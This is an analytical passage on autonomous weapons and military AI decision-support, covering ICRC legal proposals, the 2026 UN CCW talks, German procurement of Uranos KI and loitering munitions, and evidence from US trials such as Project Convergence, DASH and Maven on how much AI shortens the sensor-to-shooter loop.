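- Forces may use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- A person must be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time. If the design does not allow this, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself.

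Limits on time and area reduce the chance that the situation will change before the weapon strikes. If civilian vehicles turn up independently of one another, at an average rate of $r$ per square kilometre per hour, the chance that at least one enters an area $A$ during a time $T$ is

$$P = 1 - e^{-rAT}$$

The table uses an invented rate for a quiet rural district, one vehicle an hour for every ten square kilometres.

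| Area | Time | Vehicles expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 30 min | 0.05 | 5% |
| 4 km² | 1 hour | 0.4 | 33% |
| 25 km² | 4 hours | 10 | over 99.9% |

A commander who activates a weapon in a small area for a short time can reasonably expect no civilians to enter. With a large area and a long period, the commander has to assume that civilians will enter and that the software will spare them. A limit on the number of strikes caps the damage if the commander is wrong, because a weapon that can strike three times can make at most three mistaken attacks.

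The rule that civilians must be absent is the hardest to defend. Taken literally, it would forbid a Patriot battery from protecting a city in automatic mode, because civilians are below. Falling debris could kill some of them, but the incoming missile would probably kill more. A treaty could make an exception for defence against munitions in flight, the use Sauer considers indispensable.

### What a person must judge, and when

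The ICRC bases most of its proposal on three existing rules of the law of war. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, and proportionality forbids excessive harm to civilians. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to spare civilians, including verifying the target, choosing a suitable weapon and giving a warning.

The ICRC accepts that machines can do technical work such as measuring a vehicle's shape and heat, but says a person must decide whether vehicles with that shape and heat are lawful targets at that place and time, and whether the measurement is a good enough check.

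With a howitzer, the staff can make these judgements about a particular target shortly before the shot. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what will trigger a strike, or where and when. The ICRC therefore considers that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon. By then the commander must be satisfied that any strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and period of operation. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins, but if it began only when the software selected a target, no person would be able to make the judgement at that point.

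Under the principle of distinction, a commander who lays a barrier of drones across a road has to consider later traffic as well as current traffic. A farmer may drive a tractor along it in forty minutes. A bus that carries troops in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon, and its heat signature will not show the difference. The ICRC would therefore limit targets to objects that are military by nature, since their status is likely to be the same at the moment of the strike as it was at activation.

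Proportionality is harder to judge before anyone knows the target, as with Werner's kill box. Several states, including Germany, assess the advantage of an attack as a whole. If ten munitions attack ten radars to open a gap in an air-defence system, the commander can count the value of the gap, even if destroying one radar would achieve little. The ICRC accepts this where the strikes serve a single aim. But if the ten munitions search a district for any army vehicles, the commander has to justify each strike separately, without knowing which vehicle it will hit or who will be near it.

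The rule of precaution bears most directly on speed. The ICRC argues that a force cannot excuse a failure to protect civilians by saying that its weapon was too fast for anyone to intervene. If a slower weapon was feasible and would have let a person prevent the harm, the law may have required the force to use it. A frigate crew with 30 seconds to stop an attack has no slower option, but an army that wants to destroy a fuel depot usually does. If that army leaves its officers only seconds to decide, it has created the time pressure itself.

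The word "feasible" allows for military as well as humanitarian considerations. A commander hunting a rocket launcher that will drive off in four minutes can argue that a slower attack would fail. That may be a good reason to use a fast weapon on an open plain, but the commander still has to weigh the launcher's value against the harm to civilians, and may have to let the launcher escape.

### The UN talks

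The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. According to an ICRC submission to the UN Secretary-General, the CCW's expert group stated in 2023 that control over autonomous weapons is needed to comply with these three rules. Russia, the United States and China must have accepted that statement, since any of them could have blocked it, but they have not agreed on what control requires.

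The same year, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross called for a treaty by 2026. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* recounts that 152 states then voted for a resolution in the General Assembly. Germany and the United States were among them, while Russia voted against and China abstained. The resolution asked for a report on governments' views, so voting for it did not commit a state to a treaty.

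The expert group, under a Dutch chair, finished a detailed draft in July 2026. According to the ICRC, it would have prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also contained specific measures for human judgement and control and required testing in realistic and changing conditions. But it did not ban weapons that target people, and the negotiators had removed an earlier provision limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC asked them to add the ban and restore the limit, but still considered the draft good enough to start negotiations.

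In September the group adopted a much weaker report. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, blames those two countries. He writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies and broadcasters describe what followed in similar terms.

On 22 October, Germany, France and 48 other states called for a strict mandate to negotiate, with 25 days of talks in 2027, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). At the review conference in November, Russia objected to the agenda. NPR reported that the United States then proposed five more years of discussion about non-binding guidelines.

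Løvold describes how the supporters of a treaty gave way during the last night. They accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts instead of a "protocol". Russia still rejected the word "negotiate" and any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", so both were removed. At about 4:30 a.m. on 21 November, the delegates agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they set 2028 as the target and did not commit to binding rules.

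Germany seems to have softened its position. A month after asking for a strict mandate, it backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Several supporters of a treaty also made late concessions because they feared leaving with nothing, so Germany's shift may have been tactical.

China's position is less clear. China is not on Stanciuc's list of countries that EU diplomats accused of resisting binding rules, which includes Britain, Japan and Israel. But in a 2022 working paper, China called weapons "unacceptable" only if, among other things, nobody can stop them once they have started. Few armies want such a weapon, so a ban in those terms would forbid very little, much like Germany's rejection of lethal autonomous weapons under the ministry's definition.

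By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, had counted 130 countries in favour of binding rules. These countries could negotiate outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The resulting treaty could be much stricter than one agreed within the CCW, but Russia and the United States would probably not join.

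### Verification, adversaries and existing law

Armed forces that oppose a treaty can object that nobody could verify compliance. Inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a drone waits for an operator's approval, so they cannot check for violations the way they count missiles. The objection is stronger if Sauer is right in predicting that almost every weapon will become autonomous at the press of a button, because a force could then comply in peacetime and change a setting on the first day of a war.

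Engineers can check some limits by examining a captured munition for a self-destruct mechanism or for software that searches for human shapes, and records of an attack can show whether a person approved it. A ban can also work without inspections. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has none, and the ICRC considers it one of the most successful weapons bans. The ICRC attributes this success to governments agreeing to the ban before any army had fielded the weapons. It may soon be too late for such an early ban on autonomous weapons that attack people. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not on a large scale.

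A more serious objection is that Russia might ignore limits that Germany observes. Sauer replies that this would make little military difference, because Germany would give up only weapons it does not want. That may have been true in 2022. But if Russian infantry now advanced in small groups under heavy jamming, a drone that could find soldiers by itself would help the defenders, and a ban would deny them that help. Some states that feel threatened by Russia have already rejected a similar ban. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty against anti-personnel mines because of that threat. They include Lithuania, where Germany has a brigade.

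The military disadvantage is still limited. Under either proposal, Germany could keep its automatic defences, use autonomous weapons against tanks and radars under certain conditions, and attack infantry with drones whose operators choose the targets. The obligation to spare civilians does not depend on the enemy's conduct, so it would bind Germany even if Russia violated it.

American officials largely prefer to let each state impose its own controls under existing law. The ICRC agrees that existing law applies to autonomous weapons and forbids some of them. But governments interpret that law differently, including on when an attack begins. One army may require its commander to assess every possible strike before activating the weapon, while another may rely on the software's assessment at the moment of firing, and each can say that it obeys the law. A treaty could settle the point for its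 members, and manufacturers would know what to build.

SIPRI's Blanchard writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that policymakers have become stuck on whether to have a treaty at all. Germany does not need to wait for them to decide. The ministry could add Sauer's ban on weapons aimed at people to its nine conditions for human control, and set maximum times and areas for different kinds of terrain.

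Neither national rules of this kind nor the proposed treaty would cover decision-support systems, which the ICRC leaves out of its paper on autonomous weapons. Existing law requires an officer who approves the software's proposals to verify targets and weigh the harm to civilians, but it does not specify how long a proper judgement takes.

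## What Germany is buying and testing

Much of the first AI that German combat troops will use is decision-support software. The Bundeswehr is assessing about 30 AI tools to speed up decisions in battle and expects to introduce the first in 2027, according to *German army preparing to introduce dozens of AI systems from 2027*. Its internal list of AI projects has more than 400 entries, ranging from logistics to battlefield management.

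The two purchases that most directly affect the time between sensor and weapon are Uranos KI, a surveillance system, and a stock of loitering munitions. Both go first to Panzer Brigade 45, the armoured brigade Germany is building up in Lithuania. The brigade should have about 5,000 soldiers and 2,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *German army starts testing kamikaze drones and AI targeting tool in Lithuania* (2026).

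### Uranos KI

The German parliament's budget committee approved Uranos KI on 3 December 2025. The Bundestag agenda describes it as a project to use AI to watch large areas on NATO's eastern flank. The finance ministry marked its submission to the committee as restricted, so outsiders cannot compare the system with any performance targets the submission may contain.

Uranos KI will process reconnaissance data from drones, satellites and radar stations, according to Defense News' *New projects bring German 2025 military equipment spending near 40bn* (2025). Hübner (2026), the army's deputy chief, told members of parliament in *Keynote Parlamentarischer Abend* that the project includes new sensors as well as software. Combat battalions will get optical, acoustic and seismic sensors, on the ground and in the air, and a radio network to connect them.

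Different sensors can correct one another's mistakes. A seismic sensor beside a forest track registers the vibrations of a heavy vehicle, a microphone picks up its engine, and a drone then flies over to film it. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use the track, and 20 of them are tanks. Each sensor flags 90 percent of the tanks and, by mistake, 10 percent of everything else. If the sensors make their mistakes independently, the results look like this:

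| Sensors that must agree | Tanks flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Seismic and acoustic | 16.2 | 9.8 | 62% |
| Seismic, acoustic and camera | 14.6 | 1 | 94% |

With one sensor, staff would have to dismiss five false alarms for every tank. With three, they could trust most of the flags, but five or six tanks would drive past unnoticed. The gain is also smaller if the sensors tend to make the same mistake. A large tracked excavator, for example, may sound like a tank and shake the ground like one, so only the camera can help tell the two apart.

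Commanders will see the merged data as a single picture of the area, updated in "near real time", which can mean a delay of seconds or minutes. A vehicle moving at 36 kilometres an hour travels 100 metres in ten seconds and 1.8 kilometres in three minutes. A ten-second delay is fine for sending a drone to look again, but a three-minute delay makes the data useless for aiming at a moving vehicle. The Bundeswehr also hopes to watch large areas with fewer people, which would be useful even if it didn't speed up attacks.

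Two teams are competing for the project. Airbus is working with the drone maker Quantum Systems, and Helsing, a Munich company that specialises in military AI, is working with ARX Robotics, which builds ground robots. The business newspaper Handelsblatt put the cost at about €170 million. According to osna.fm's *Germany Contracts Airbus, Helsing for AI-Powered Surveillance System*, each team will deliver four complete systems, which the Bundeswehr will test side by side for several years before choosing one for series production.

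The schedule has already slipped. heise's *Surveillance AI for the Bundeswehr* described an earlier plan in which parliament would approve the purchase in the summer and the brigade would have the winning system as early as 2026. Parliament approved the purchase in December, and the Bundeswehr now plans to give a first version to two of the brigade's combat battalions by mid-2027.

Hübner then wants to equip every brigade in stages, which is difficult to combine with several years of comparative testing. Waiting for the result would leave most brigades without a system for years, but if the army equips them sooner, some soldiers will learn to fight with a system that later loses the competition. The brigade in Lithuania will probably have to accept that risk, since it needs the equipment first.

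### From a marked vehicle to a munition

The army wants to add short-range loitering munitions to Uranos KI from the end of 2027. Hübner aims to connect reconnaissance and attack closely at battalion level. This appears to be the link to weapons that Werner expects in a later version.

Such a link passes a target's position and classification from the surveillance software to the software that controls the munition, so nobody has to read coordinates over the radio or retype them. This saves time and prevents some errors, which can be serious: a single wrong digit can move an aiming point by kilometres. Copying coordinates does not involve deciding whether to attack, so automating it does not by itself remove any human judgement.

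Before a drone takes off, a commander decides where it should search and for what. If the software then marks an enemy mortar vehicle behind a farm, a soldier can check the drone's image to see whether the vehicle really is a mortar carrier. An officer can then weigh its value against the danger to anyone in the farmhouse, and approve or refuse the attack. An operator launches the munition, watches its camera and, as long as the radio link holds, can break off the attack if a child comes out of the door. Afterwards someone looks at the damage and decides whether to send another munition.

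The link can keep all these steps or only the first, because the same connection that carries a proposal to an officer could carry an order straight to the munition. The BMVg rule that a person should take part "whenever possible" does not settle which steps must remain. The army has not publicly said which of the later steps it will make compulsory for Uranos KI, and a single software update could change which ones are required.

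Moving the decision to the battalion may save more time than the software does. A request no longer has to go up to the brigade and wait behind others before the brigade assigns an artillery battery. But part of the saving comes from having fewer people look at the target, because a battalion has a smaller staff. The officer who approves the attack may also be directing a company under fire.

### Three loitering munitions

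Germany long avoided the armed drones known as loitering munitions and decided to buy them only in 2025. On 25 February 2026, the budget committee approved the first contracts, with Helsing and the Berlin company Stark. AFP's *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026) gives their combined value as €536 million. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* breaks this down into about €270 million for 4,300 of Helsing's HX-2 drones and the same for 2,200 of Stark's Virtus drones.

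If the money bought only munitions, an HX-2 would cost about €63,000 and a Virtus about €123,000. The real prices are probably lower, since such contracts often include other items. A planned contract with Rheinmetall, for example, also covered ground stations and initial training. It was initially worth about €300 million and capped at around €2.4 billion, according to a Reuters report cited by junge Welt. The Bundeswehr has since also ordered Rheinmetall's FV-014 Raider munition.

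The framework with Helsing and Stark allows for up to €4.4 billion and a five-digit number of munitions by 2029, but the parliamentary committee limited purchases to €1 billion per company and has to approve any further spending. These conditions don't regulate who may approve an attack or whether the munitions may search for targets by themselves.

Hübner wants these weapons mainly because of a shortage of artillery. New howitzers and rocket launchers will not arrive in large numbers until 2028, and crews must then train on them. He believes only loitering munitions can substantially close the gap. The army plans a first battery for the brigade in Lithuania and a second for Panzer Brigade 21, which will serve as a permanent test unit. Later, every artillery battalion in a brigade or division is to have one.

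So the army would want loitering munitions even if they did nothing to shorten the time between sensor and weapon.

The first order is small for a long war. By Hübner's figures, Russia used 200,000 to 300,000 small drones near the front in Ukraine in 2025. At that rate, 6,500 munitions would last eight to twelve days. The comparison is rough because many of the Russian drones are simpler and some only carry cameras. A faster loop also uses up munitions faster. If software allows a battalion to attack 20 targets a day instead of five, a stock of 200 munitions lasts ten days instead of 40.

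dpa's *German army to expand drone deployment* (2026) describes Freuding's wish to expand drones and autonomous weapon systems quickly, and his view that armoured and drone units must learn to work together. Buying the munitions is the easier half of this. A tank company also needs to know when drones are overhead, whose they are and what they have been told to attack.

### What the trials measured

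In the 2026 trial, Quantum Systems' Vector reconnaissance drone searched for targets, and Stark's Minerva software passed the drone's data to its own Virtus loitering munition. By 2027, the Bundeswehr wants a usable version that it can extend to more units.

Defence Blog describes software that manages reconnaissance and can also "authorize and direct the strike". Taken literally, this would mean that no person approved the attack. The sentence is weak evidence for such a far-reaching claim because it describes the general idea of the technology and does not come from the Bundeswehr. The only person quoted is a senior vice-president at Stark, who calls networked AI weapons "already decisive" and whose company sells them. The article concludes that the systems worked reliably under battlefield conditions but doesn't give the number of flights, hits or failures.

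The November 2026 exercise in Lithuania, called Freedom Shield, is better evidence because the future user's troops took part. *Brigade 45 „Litauen“ testet Loitering Munition* (Linnemann, 2026) describes plans for about 3,800 soldiers from eight NATO countries, 700 drones of various types, electronic warfare including jamming, and six days of combined combat at the Rūdninkai training area. On 22 November, while Freuding watched, Helsing and Stark munitions with inert warheads dived onto main battle tanks and hit them.

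The hits show that both munitions can strike a tank on a training ground. The Straits Times does not report the hit rate, the time from detection to impact, or who approved the strikes. Linnemann's general description of such weapons also does not specify whether an operator or the software picks the tank.

A few days earlier, German troops had tried Helsing's targeting software Clarity for the first time. It sorts data from satellites, drones and other sensors "faster than any human" and recommends what to do. The claimed speed is believable, but it applies only to the analysis, and someone still has to accept the recommendations. Helsing is one of the two contractors for Uranos KI, but the Clarity trial may not have been a test of that system.

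Freuding, who will become the Bundeswehr's chief of defence in February 2027, called both the munitions and the software indispensable. Unlike Stark and Helsing, he does not sell either, and his judgement draws on years of organising German arms supplies to Ukraine. But his comment was an opinion about modern war in general, not a finding from the exercise.

A more informative trial would not be difficult to run, because an exercise with 700 drones and active jamming provides most of what it needs. The trial would record when each target first came within a sensor's range, when the software marked it, when a person approved the attack and when the munition hit. A second team would look for the same targets with maps and voice radio. Some of the vehicles would be dummies or civilian lorries, and the exercise staff would jam the radios part of the time. The army could then tell how many minutes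 the software saved at each step, and whether the faster team attacked more of the wrong vehicles.

### Research in simulators

The Bundeswehr university in Hamburg, with industrial partners including Hensoldt, developed GhostPlay, a virtual battlefield on which AI works out tactics for air defences and for the drones that attack them. Researchers can repeat an engagement thousands of times in a simulator, which no army can do with real munitions. Air defence is a sensible place to start because defenders may have only seconds to react, and their main choices, such as when to switch on a radar or which drone to shoot first, are fairly easy to model.

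The results of such a simulation depend heavily on its assumptions about the equipment. Suppose the software discovers a tactic that works only if a radar detects a drone on three passes in a row. If the programmers assume a detection rate of 95 percent per pass, the tactic succeeds 86 percent of the time. If the real radar's rate in rain is 80 percent, it succeeds 51 percent of the time. Simulation is good at suggesting tactics that people have not thought of, but someone has to test them with real sensors before a crew relies on them.

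Two Fraunhofer institutes have worked on the human role. Fraunhofer IOSB developed ABUL, software for analysts who evaluate drone video. It steadies the picture, joins frames into a larger view and marks moving objects, which the analyst then identifies. Fraunhofer FKIE, which specialises in command and communications, worked with Airbus on the responsible use of AI in the Future Combat Air System, a planned family of crewed aircraft and drones. One result was a demonstrator for finding enemy air defences. The software proposes likely vehicles in the drones' images, and the operator can examine the evidence for each before accepting it.

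The demonstrator shows that engineers can build a display that encourages operators to check the system's proposals. It doesn't show whether operators will do so under pressure, but researchers can test that by planting false proposals. If operators reject 18 out of 20 false proposals when they have a minute for each, but only eight when they have five seconds, the problem is the lack of time rather than the display.

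### Radios, contracts and updates

The Bundeswehr's biggest obstacle to a faster loop is a digital radio network that does not yet work well enough. The programme, D-LBO, is supposed to connect the army's vehicles and headquarters. According to IMI (2026), a research group critical of German rearmament, the budget committee approved €1.35 billion in December 2022 for about 20,000 radios from the Munich company Rohde & Schwarz, and the army has to fit them into thousands of vehicles.

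Forty months later, Hübner told members of parliament that technical progress on D-LBO was "not yet satisfactory" and had seriously affected the readiness of the army's units. He said that everything else was worth nothing if the army could not transmit its data and turn them into a coherent picture. He had a reason to stress what was missing, since his listeners decide on funding and the host was an association that supports the army. But an army leader gains little by admitting that an expensive programme is damaging readiness, so his statement is more credible than a manufacturer's claim that everything already works.

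Some simple arithmetic shows why the radios matter so much:

$$t_{\text{transmit}} = \frac{\text{size of the message}}{\text{data rate}}$$

A one-megabyte image contains eight million bits, so it takes 80 seconds to send over a radio link that carries 100,000 bits a second. If ten vehicles share the link and each sends an image, the last one arrives after more than 13 minutes. A faster image-recognition program at headquarters would barely reduce the delay, because most of it comes from transmitting the images.

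One way round this is to run the software on the drone and send only the result. A message such as "Tank, 94 percent, at this position" fits into about 1,000 bits and arrives in a hundredth of a second. But the officer who has to approve the attack then sees only a symbol on a map and can't tell if the software has mistaken an excavator for a tank. A small picture of just the vehicle, at 20 kilobytes, takes 1.6 seconds and allows at least a rough check. A weak network therefore makes it tempting to leave the person out, even if nobody ever decides to.

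Uranos KI will have its own radio network for its sensors, which should make it less dependent on D-LBO within a battalion, but information still has to travel beyond the battalion. The army has used NATO's version of Maven in exercises at division and corps level. Battalions are to get Uranos KI, separate software for managing unmanned systems, and more functions in their existing battle management system. Hübner wants to connect all of these as quickly and fully as technology permits. Until that happens, when a battalion finds a target that only a distant rocket launcher can reach, soldiers may have to copy the target's details between several programs.

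The long-term remedy is called "software-defined defence". *Software Defined Defence* (2023), a joint paper by the industry associations BDSV, BDLI and Bitkom and the defence ministry (BMVg), proposes separating a weapon's software from its hardware. Standard interfaces would allow the Bundeswehr to add or replace a program without rebuilding the hardware, and to use the same program in several weapons.

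For AI, this would mean a regular update cycle. When an enemy changes its camouflage or radio signals, the army would collect examples, developers would retrain and test the program, someone would certify it, and the new version would go out to the troops. The cycle would have to keep up with the pace of innovation in Ukraine, which Hübner puts at a few weeks.

The difficulties are as much legal as technical. Suppose a munition's software no longer recognises tanks under a new type of netting. The army owns the drone images that show the netting, one company owns the recognition program, and another built the munition. Someone needs the right to train the program on the images, and someone must be liable if the revised program attacks a bus. The joint paper calls for the Bundeswehr to "open" its traditional contracts with manufacturers and use them to settle these questions. The contributors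 included Helsing, Airbus and Hensoldt, which would all like to sell software to the Bundeswehr for years after a weapon is delivered. Their diagnosis may still be right, but the paper mostly lists matters for further study and gives no example of a weapon that the Bundeswehr updated faster this way.

Ordinary procurement adds to the delay. In December 2025, the committee released more than €2.5 billion for 11 projects, including Uranos KI. *Mehr als 2,5 Milliarden Euro für elf Beschaffungsvorhaben* (wwi mail-service, 2025) forecast that most of the money would be spent, and the equipment would begin reaching the troops, only after 2026.

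In Linnemann's interview *Brigade 45* (2026), the brigade's commander, Brigadier General Christoph Huber, says his unit has top priority and will get everything it needs. By full equipment he mainly means having all the planned material, above all the main weapons. A brigade could meet that definition with every tank and howitzer in place and still lack a network that gets drone reports to them in time.

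Hübner sees the purchase of the loitering munitions as a model for better procurement. The army buys or borrows a few examples for testing and signs a contract that it can end at fixed milestones. Meanwhile it sets up the units that will use the weapon, so that trained soldiers are ready when series production begins. He told the politicians that the army could not wait for perfection. This is a good rule for an airframe or a battery, where a weak first version reduces range somewhat. It is riskier for the software that distinguishes a tank from a tractor, and it conflicts with the ministry's own demand that high-risk systems be tested without a single failure.

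## Does the faster side win?

The German army is willing to buy imperfect software because its leaders, including Freuding, expect the faster side to win. Whether they are right depends partly on how long a target stays where the sensor found it, which no headquarters controls.

### How long a target stays

Suppose that rocket launchers stay exposed for ten minutes on average and leave at random. A launcher that has already waited five minutes is then no more likely to leave in the next minute than one that has just arrived. If the attacker needs $T$ minutes from detection to impact, the chance that the launcher is still there is

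$$P = e^{-T/10}$$

| Time from detection to impact | Chance that the launcher is still there |
|---|---|
| 20 min | 14% |
| 8.5 min | 43% |
| 2 min | 82% |
| 20 s | 97% |
| 2 s | 99.7% |

The 8.5 minutes are the total with AI from the earlier step-by-step example.

A force that cuts its loop from 20 minutes to two catches six times as many launchers. Going from two minutes to 20 seconds adds only 15 launchers in every hundred, and a further cut to two seconds adds three. The later cuts add less because they save much less time, even though each minute saved is worth slightly more than the one before it. A person could use the 100 seconds between a two-minute loop and a 20-second one to look at the target. Keeping that time means missing about 15 more launchers in every hundred, which is a real loss but a much smaller one than a slow headquarters causes.

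The result changes if targets don't leave at random. If a crew always drives off after four minutes, cutting the attack time from five minutes to three turns certain escape into a certain hit, but further cuts add nothing. Speed hardly matters against a fuel depot, which stays put. If a missile will hit a ship in 30 seconds, cutting the response time from 20 minutes to two doesn't help, but cutting it to 20 seconds may save the ship. This is why even Sauer, who wants binding limits, accepts machine speed for defence against munitions.

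Enemies also adapt. If launcher crews learn to leave after five minutes on average, an attacker with a two-minute loop sees its chance of catching one fall from 82% to 67%, and has to halve its time again to get back to 82%. When two artillery batteries have found each other, only their relative speed matters, so neither gains anything if both halve their times.

### Twenty seconds in the desert

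In 2020 the US Army claimed to have cut its sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, nearly the whole reduction shown in the table, at Project Convergence. This was the first in a series of yearly demonstrations, held that September at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona and based on imagined battles in 2035. A program called FIRESTORM passed on reconnaissance data, recommended the best weapon for each target and assigned that weapon to it, according to the U.S. Army's *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise*.

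The claim depends on where the measurement ends. In C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020), the 20 seconds run from collecting the sensor data to ordering a weapon to engage, which leaves out the shell's flight. If the flight takes a minute, the loop lasts 80 seconds, and the chance of catching the launcher in the example falls from 97% to 88%. Before the exercise began, General Mike Murray, who headed the Army's modernisation command, used a different end point. According to Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, he said that earlier experiments had needed less than 20 seconds until the artillery opened fire.

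The starting figure is also uncertain. Developers told Fox News that the process had shrunk from "as much as 20 minutes" to "as little as 20-seconds in some cases". That compares the slowest old time with the fastest new one. If the typical times were, say, 12 minutes and two minutes, the process became six times faster rather than sixty times faster.

The demonstrations used two sensors, two weapons and two targets, according to the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts*. This made the task easy in one important respect, because two weapons can be paired with two targets in only two ways and no request had to wait in a long queue. Even so, Roque (2020), who watched for the defence publication Janes on 23 September, reported multiple misfires. C4ISRNET adds that the time depended on the quality of the network and the number of relays the data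 passed through, which are the German army's weakest points.

Project Convergence showed that software can remove most of the clerical delay when engineers have prepared every connection. It did not set a fast force against a slow one, so it provides little evidence about which would win.

### People against software in Las Vegas

The US Air Force has run a better test, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which military staff and software work on the same simulated problems in an office in Las Vegas. The series began in 2025. Each experiment covers a small part of command, and software companies get about two weeks to write their tools on site.

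| Experiment | Task | People | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose weapons for identified targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draw up plans that combine several services | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans usable | Under 1 minute, 97% usable for the best tool |

In DASH 1, staff worked through one scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new prototypes, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment*. The Air Force claimed that planning with the prototypes was seven times faster, with no increase in mistakes. But people who have just solved one problem tend to solve a similar one faster, so practice may explain part of the gain.

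Reports of the DASH 2 results differ. Major General Robert Claude gave the numbers in the table, from which Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was 400 times faster, measured in options per second. Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the project, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster. A participant quoted in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* put the time without AI at about ten minutes. These figures can't all describe the same measurement. The 400 figure is the least useful, because a commander needs one good option soon rather than 1.25 options every second.

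Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Nobody can compare 300 ways of attacking one target in the middle of a battle, so users depend on the tool's ranking, which is useful only if the options at the top are good.

The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Claude was less satisfied, saying that not all the machine's plans were viable and that its errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Both accounts can be true if people also make many errors, but subtle errors take longer to find, which uses up some of the time saved. About 70% of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid. The Air Force says that a single correction would have raised this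 to over 90%, but that figure is a forecast.

DASH 3 is the most impressive of the three because the software was better as well as faster. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the results for the Air Force. The tools weighed fuel, time, routes and risk, and the best of them produced twice the share of usable plans that the people did.

Ohlund himself explained to Breaking Defense why the comparison favours the software. The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training, which was mostly in air operations, and put them under time pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the people forgot some of it. The company with the best tool had cleaned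 up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). In a real war, somebody would have to do that work again whenever the situation changed. The 97% is also the result for the best of several tools, and the best human team may have done much better than the 48% reported for people in general.

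Still, unfamiliar problems under time pressure are common in war, and forgetting the briefing is a real weakness. The result is good evidence that software can draft plans faster, and often better, than tired or inexperienced staff. It is weaker evidence about the whole loop, because drafting options is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. If all 13 took equally long, making one instantaneous would save less than 8% of the time.

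The Air Force began to test longer chains in May 2026, when it linked three tools from different companies. One identified objects, another matched weapons to them, and the third produced plans. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that a task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier and that they could now do five or six in that time, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. This is one officer's impression, and the Air Force was still analysing the data. But a five- or sixfold gain is a more believable estimate for a working headquarters than a 400-fold one, because it includes the time people take to read the proposals and choose among them.

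### Maven in exercises, in Iran and in NATO

In Maven's best-known result, a cell of about 20 people matched one of more than 2,000, but this concerns labour more than time. C4ISRNET reported that by August 2024, passing on a target in the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises took less than a minute.

Maven saves time mainly by collecting information. Drew Cukor, the retired colonel who founded the project, estimated that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. He is quoted in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an account by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws partly on unpublished documents from Palantir, which supplies the system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's head of AI, recalled people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

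Cukor's figures are a rough guess by someone with a stake in the project, but they support the best argument for speed. If software did all the collecting instantly and people spent as long analysing each target as before, the work would go 33 times faster. Shortening the analysis too, which takes only 3% of the original time, would save very little more, and all of that time would come from human judgement.

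The US used Maven in its 2026 war with Iran and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what CSIS believes was possible before Maven. That is about 42 targets an hour, far below the thousand decisions an hour that Probasco describes as the army's goal, though the goal also includes decisions to dismiss a target.

The number of strikes does not measure the speed of the loop. The United States chose when to begin the war, so its staff could have prepared many of the targets beforehand. After three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor's *AI war five things know about Project Maven* (2026). The software had presumably not become slower, so a shortage of worthwhile targets, weapons or aircraft, or a political decision to strike less, would better explain the drop. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had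 performed. A count of targets is also a poor measure of success, because the first day's targets included a school in a former military building, where Iran says 168 children died.

Faster recognition is not necessarily more accurate. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports that in older tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and did worse outside deserts. CSIS believes the system has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no new accuracy figures.

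NATO's version of the Maven Smart System reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* reports that it is cleared for classified networks and for use in "everything, including exercises, missions and activities". This status means that the system meets NATO's requirements, but it is not evidence of success in combat. In March, Vice Admiral James Morley, the deputy commander of a NATO headquarters that was about to receive the system, told Janes that the alliance was only "at the foothills of understanding" what it could do.

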